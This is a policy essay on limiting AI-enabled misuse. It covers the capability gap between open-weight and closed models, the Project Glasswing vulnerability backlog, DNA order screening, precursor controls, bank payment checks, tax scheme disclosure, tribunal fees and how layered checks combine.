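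Open-weight models are roughly "a few months" behind the leading models, so Schneier is too pessimistic when he says that small ones are already as good. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind comparable closed models at hacking. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind.

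The gap in general ability may be smaller. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

Such estimates depend on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because the outside companies that ran the open models for the private tests ran them badly. The gap also varies between tasks. TechInformed reports that on 41 difficult tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code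 of its choice, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

Even with published weights, some models are far too large for a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, so most people who wanted to run it would have to rent machines. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that the companies renting out the machines could check their customers. That barrier is weaker for GLM-5.3, which is about a tenth of the size, and it will weaken further as smaller models improve.

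### What a few months are worth

A delay can be valuable even if everyone eventually gets the same model. Suppose attackers could use a new model to do $100 million of damage a month until defenders fix the flaws it can find, which takes six months with the model's help. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, the damage comes to $600 million. If defenders get it four months earlier, attackers have two months before the flaws are fixed, and the damage falls to $200 million. But if defenders do nothing with those four months, the damage is still $600 million and comes later.

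Project Glasswing was an attempt to use such a delay. About five months after it began, Fasano and colleagues reported that a model with similar abilities was freely available with weak safeguards. By then the defenders had found thousands of flaws, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the repair, which can take too long. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could exploit six recent releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, before the repairs reached users.

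Lawfare is therefore right about where lasting protection has to come from, but it underrates safeguards on closed models, which give governments and companies some of the time they need to secure their systems. Open-weight models can also help with that work. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts such models, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A critic quoted in the same article replies that hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

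Governments could try to lengthen the delay. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, but doesn't say whether the rules would cover published weights. The Next Web reports that the US government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models doesn't appear to include open-weight ones. Because attackers can choose which model to use, any such effort is limited by the least careful developer of a capable model.

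A few months' delay helps less in biology than in computer security. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which was long enough to find some software flaws but not to develop and distribute a vaccine. Amodei hopes for earlier detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air, better protective equipment and faster vaccines, but he expects these defences to remain limited for now, because a disease spreads by itself while a response requires organising huge numbers of people. Much of this work would take years. Filtering the training data of open-weight models therefore matters more in biology, since it could keep dangerous knowledge out of them for longer than the usual few months.

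## Barriers outside AI services

Some protections work whichever AI model an attacker uses, because they block access to something else the attacker needs, such as materials, an unpatched software flaw or a bank transfer. These protections place duties on laboratories, banks and volunteers who may have nothing to do with AI, and much of the burden falls on honest people.

| Measure | Who must act | A sign that it is failing |
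|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it | Companies fill test orders they should refuse |
| Controlling chemical ingredients | Sellers, customs officers and police | Illegal producers soon find another source |
| Repairing software | The people who maintain it and the organisations that use it | Reports of flaws arrive faster than repairs |
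| Checking payments | The banks at both ends | Losses move to payments the checks don't cover |
| Disclosing tax schemes | Advisers and taxpayers | Audits uncover schemes nobody disclosed |
| Charging filing fees | Courts and tribunals | Claims fall, but the rest are no more likely to succeed |

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. Someone who wanted to build a virus from scratch would need such DNA, so the company can act as a gatekeeper by comparing each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is.

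In October 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether companies that sell synthetic DNA would catch dangerous orders. They lightly disguised their orders, and 36 of 38 providers filled one they should have caught. UNMC, the University of Nebraska's medical centre, reports that the researchers received all the genetic material needed to recreate the influenza virus of 1918. Esvelt, who heads the laboratory, writes in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that even companies that checked their orders sent the material. The test didn't show what a novice could have done with the DNA, because turning it into a virus takes difficult laboratory work.

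Screening software has improved since then. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a test of four programs recently updated to catch dangerous proteins redesigned with AI. Two caught them reliably and exceeded US guidelines, and upgrades improved the other two. But companies still have to install the software, act on its warnings and check their customers, and only a repeat of the MIT test could show how many do.

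American companies used to screen synthetic DNA orders voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the US government made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* article. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which will have to verify customers' identities and screen their orders. The government is phasing in these requirements over 340 days, so the last should take effect in October 2027.

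The policy doesn't cover people without federal funding, who probably include most potential attackers. It could still reach some of them indirectly, because a company that has to screen its federally funded customers may find it simplest to screen everybody. Esvelt hopes this will happen. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close the gap by law. One bill would make gene-synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). It was introduced in January 2026 but has not become law.

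EU law doesn't yet require screening either. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to approve it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may spread faster than treaties because foreign companies will want to keep selling to the United States.

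The people who will carry out the American policy may struggle. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening, but warns that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has a lot to do in a short time and no guarantee of enough money. Esvelt expects biosafety officers at research institutions to have a lot of extra work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

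*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. More than 80% of companies that sell DNA should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Honest customers should still be able to get DNA cheaply and easily. If the 90% applies only to companies that screen, about 72% of all companies (0.8 × 0.9) would have effective screening. An attacker who picked a company at random would then have a 28% chance of finding one without it, and an attacker who knew which companies lacked it could easily choose one of those.

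Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies that keep attackers from finding out which companies are careless. Publishing each company's test results would shame the careless ones but also reveal them to attackers. A regulator could publish only the totals and give each company its own result in private.

### Controlling chemical ingredients

Governments also control *precursors*, the chemicals used to make other chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare and limit certain chemicals. EU rules in force since February 2021 bar the public from buying some ingredients of explosives without a licence, and give sellers 24 hours to report a suspicious purchase. The United States loosened one control in July 2023, when Congress let the law expire that had required high-risk chemical plants to protect their stocks from terrorists.

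It is hard to measure how many attacks such rules prevent, but there is good data on the effects of a sudden shortage in the drug trade. In 1995 US authorities shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. In *The War on Drugs* (2009), the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found that the drug's price then tripled, its purity fell from about 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions fell by half. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions had largely recovered after 18 months.

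The controls worked only until producers found other suppliers. A terrorist might find that harder, having no established trade to rely on and more to fear from each new contact. But a shortage that halves the supply of a drug prevents a lot of harm, while a terrorist may need only one successful purchase. Reports by sellers are therefore probably more important against terrorists than against drug producers.

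If AI can help people like the Sinaloa cartel's chemistry students make precursors themselves, controls on finished precursors will lose some of their effect, and governments may have to extend the controls to more ordinary chemicals. Each extension affects more honest buyers, such as hobbyists and small businesses.

### Project Glasswing and the repair backlog

Defenders can make software safer against attackers using any AI model by repairing its flaws, and Project Glasswing gave them an early start. When the project began on 7 April 2026, twelve organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Internet Governance Project, more than forty others that maintain important software also took part. These organisations searched their own programs for flaws, while Anthropic searched open-source software, which has public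 code and often depends on volunteers.

Organisations with their own programmers could repair flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found using an older Claude model on an earlier version. Open-source projects were slower. By late May their maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to send fewer reports.

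By November the backlog was much larger. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that in two months Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings to its total but marked only 15 more as fixed.

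But the figure of 217 is too low. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck counted only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows that maintainers had released repairs for 629 flaws by 2 November. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 in early September, so the increase over those two months was 208 rather than 15. But maintainers also received roughly 2,800 more reports in that time, or about 13 for every additional repair.

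By Anthropic's count, 4,458 of the 5,087 reported flaws still had no known repair, but they may be less dangerous than they sound. Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of its reports to maintainers without an independent check. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 reports described no vulnerability and rated another six as low severity. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model that found the flaws, so both have an interest in how people read these numbers. Neither count covers the repairs that companies such as Microsoft make to their own products.

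AI can write repairs too, but experts have to check them, so the shortage of experts that once protected neglected software from attack now delays its repair. The Internet Governance Project describes a test of AI agents on 63 software crashes. The best correctly repaired about 71% of them, but around 20% of their repairs passed every automatic check and were still wrong. Some of these removed the symptom and left the cause, and others broke something else.

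Anthropic has nevertheless decided to give maintainers less time. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that, for flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027, it will normally publish serious ones after 30 days instead of 90. The company argues that when one model can find a flaw, other models are increasingly likely to find it too. RAND's old estimate of 0.145 public discoveries per flaw per year implies only about a 3.5% chance that outsiders will find and publish a given flaw within 90 days. If AI made such discoveries 20 times as frequent (an invented figure), the chance would be 51% in 90 days and 21% in 30. However, already overloaded maintainers may miss the shorter deadline, and attackers would then learn about flaws that still have no repair.

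EU law now puts some of this burden on manufacturers. Since September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required them to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. From December 2027 they will also have to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. No general US law requires private companies to repair their software.

### Organisations that can't patch quickly

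A repair, or *patch*, protects a system only after someone installs it. A small hospital may have one technician, who can't restart a machine while a patient is using it. The manufacturer may no longer exist, or may refuse to support equipment that the hospital has altered. Anthropic exempts critical infrastructure and other hard-to-update systems from its new deadlines and agrees a timetable with the supplier instead, but attackers who find the same flaw may exploit it sooner.

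Such organisations need protections that work even when they haven't repaired a particular flaw, or don't know that an AI model has found it. *Project Glasswing* recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs. The second proof would have blocked the method that criminals used against Snowflake's customers. A hospital can also cut old equipment off from the internet, so that someone abroad who finds a flaw in a printer can't reach the printer.

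Organisations can also get outside help. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reports that Anthropic has recruited 11 firms to bring Claude to the defenders of industrial systems. Suppliers can also update their customers' devices automatically, so that thousands of small organisations don't have to. But one faulty update can then reach every customer at once. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals.

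### Checking and slowing payments

Banks can stop a fraud even when AI has made the deception fully convincing, because the victim's money still has to pass through them. Britain has tried three measures. Since 2020 large banks have checked whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. Since October 2024 a bank that suspects fraud has been able to delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours. In the same month the regulator began requiring banks to reimburse most people tricked into sending money within the country, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so a bank that lets money mules open accounts now bears part of the loss.

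Losses from this kind of fraud rose from £421 million in 2020 to £583 million in 2021, just after the name checks began, and then fell to £451 million in 2024, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The rise doesn't prove that the checks failed, because the pandemic had moved much of life online and losses might have risen further without them. But a name check mainly helps people who are mistaken about whose account they are paying, and someone deceived by a fake online romance will send money to whatever name the fraudster gives.

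The number of cases fell by 8% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, but losses rose by 12%, so the average loss rose by about 22% (1.12 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 1.22). Banks may have become better at stopping small frauds than large investment frauds, but half a year's totals aren't enough to establish this or to separate the effect of reimbursement from that of delays.

Reimbursement has helped victims. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, banks returned about 88% of the money lost in cases covered by Britain's scheme in its first nine months. This moves the loss to the banks, and reduces what criminals take only if the banks respond by stopping more fraud. The scheme doesn't cover payments abroad or in cryptocurrency, which matter most in romance-baiting. In the United States, federal law generally protects people from transfers they didn't authorise, but not from those a scammer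 persuaded them to make.

Delays and identity checks also affect honest customers. Someone whose payment is held can lose the house they are buying, and people without standard documents may be unable to open an account. AI also makes strict document checks less useful, because it can produce convincing forgeries.

*Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023), by the legal scholars Brett Frischmann and Susan Benesch, argues that governments should sometimes require technology companies to add deliberate delays, because a pause gives people time to think. Companies usually treat such friction as waste. The paper is mainly about online speech in the United States, where the Constitution restricts what governments can regulate. American courts accept limits on the time, place and manner of speech, such as a ban on loudspeakers at night, if the limits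 apply whatever the speaker says, serve an important purpose and leave other ways to communicate. A rule that slowed everyone's messages equally might pass this test.

WhatsApp introduced friction of this kind in 2020, when it let users forward widely shared messages to only one chat at a time. It reported that these forwards fell by 70%. Users could still copy and resend the text, but most evidently didn't.

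Payments raise a similar problem, because a bank can rarely tell whether a recipient is a swindler or a relative in trouble. Banks could avoid having to guess by briefly delaying every large first payment to a new recipient. The delay would help most against frauds that depend on panic, such as a call that uses a cloned voice to ask for bail money that night. It would help less when the swindler has sent affectionate messages for two months, because the victim may wait three days and then pay.

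### Tax schemes and tribunal claims

Tax authorities can't close a loophole until they know about it, so many governments require people to disclose elaborate schemes. In the United States, taxpayers must tell the IRS if they take part in a transaction on its list of abusive schemes. Advisers who earn substantial fees from such a scheme must report it and keep a list of clients. An adviser who fails to report it can face a penalty of $200,000 or half the fees, whichever is greater. The penalty on the $128 million in fees that KPMG earned from its shelters would be $64 million.

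This approach depends on having an adviser to punish. EU rules give advisers 30 days to report certain cross-border tax arrangements, but pass the duty to the taxpayer if no adviser took part. That formally covers schemes people design with AI, but a taxpayer working alone may be the only person who knows about the scheme, whereas a firm with hundreds of clients risks one of them talking.

Britain has required people to disclose tax avoidance schemes since 2004. In 2012 its National Audit Office found that they had disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years, and that the tax authority had about 41,000 open avoidance cases. Officials learned from the disclosures what to look for, but promoters kept inventing schemes, and investigating them took years.

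Once a government closes a loophole, nobody can use it, no matter who found it. Legislators can also act against schemes that nobody has thought of yet. For example, a 2010 US law penalises transactions that have no real economic purpose apart from saving tax. The penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the transaction. But under such a law, honest businesses can't always be sure whether a court will accept an unusual arrangement.

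Charging a fee can reduce the number of claims that overloaded tribunals receive, but it can also keep out people with good cases. From 2013, workers in Britain had to pay up to £1,200 to bring a claim against an employer, and claims fell by about two-thirds. If the fee had mainly deterred people with hopeless cases, a larger share of the remaining claims should have succeeded, but a smaller share did. The Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful in 2017 because they prevented people from getting justice.

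The fees seem to have deterred small claims more than weak ones. Even the simplest claim cost £390 to pursue, and few workers would risk that to recover £500. A refundable deposit would target weak claims better, but officials would have to decide which claims are hopeless, and they are already short of the expert time that takes.

### How much a second check adds

None of these measures is reliable alone, so authorities often combine several. A second check helps less if it fails in the same cases as the first. The numbers in this example are invented.

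Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 fraudulent payments, and a bank has two checks that each miss 10% of them. The first check misses 100. If the checks fail independently, the second misses 10 of those 100, and 1% of the fraudulent payments get through. If both checks fail in exactly the same cases, all 100 get through, and the second check has added nothing. In general,

*share that gets through = m × q*

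where *m* is the share the first check misses and *q* is the share of those that the second check also misses. To estimate *q*, the bank has to try the second check on cases that have already passed the first. The second check's overall miss rate of 10% could be badly misleading.

Two checks are likely to fail together if they rely on the same evidence. A good forged passport may fool both the bank that opens an account and the phone company that issues the number to which the bank sends security codes. Calling the customer's employer would rely on different evidence. DNA suppliers that check both the sequence and the customer also use separate evidence, since disguising a sequence doesn't help a buyer pass as a virologist.

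Independent checks also burden honest people more than checks that make the same mistakes. If two checks each wrongly stop 1% of a million honest payments, together they will stop 19,900 payments if they are independent (1 − 0.99² = 1.99%), but only 10,000 if they always make the same mistakes.

A criminal can also try again after a blocked attempt. Suppose each blocked attempt has a 20% chance of ending the criminal's activity, through an arrest or the loss of a vital account. If *s* is the chance that an attempt gets through, the criminal's chance of eventually succeeding is *s* / (*s* + 0.2 × (1 − *s*)).

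| How the checks fail | *q* | Attempts that get through | Eventual success with a 20% risk per blocked attempt | Eventual success with no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 1% | 5% | 100% |
| Often together | 50% | 5% | 21% | 100% |
| In the same cases | 100% | 10% | 36% | 100% |

If nothing happens to people whose attempts fail, even two independent checks will only delay a criminal who keeps trying. AI makes repeated attempts easy, so banks and suppliers need to report the attempts they block, and someone has to investigate them.
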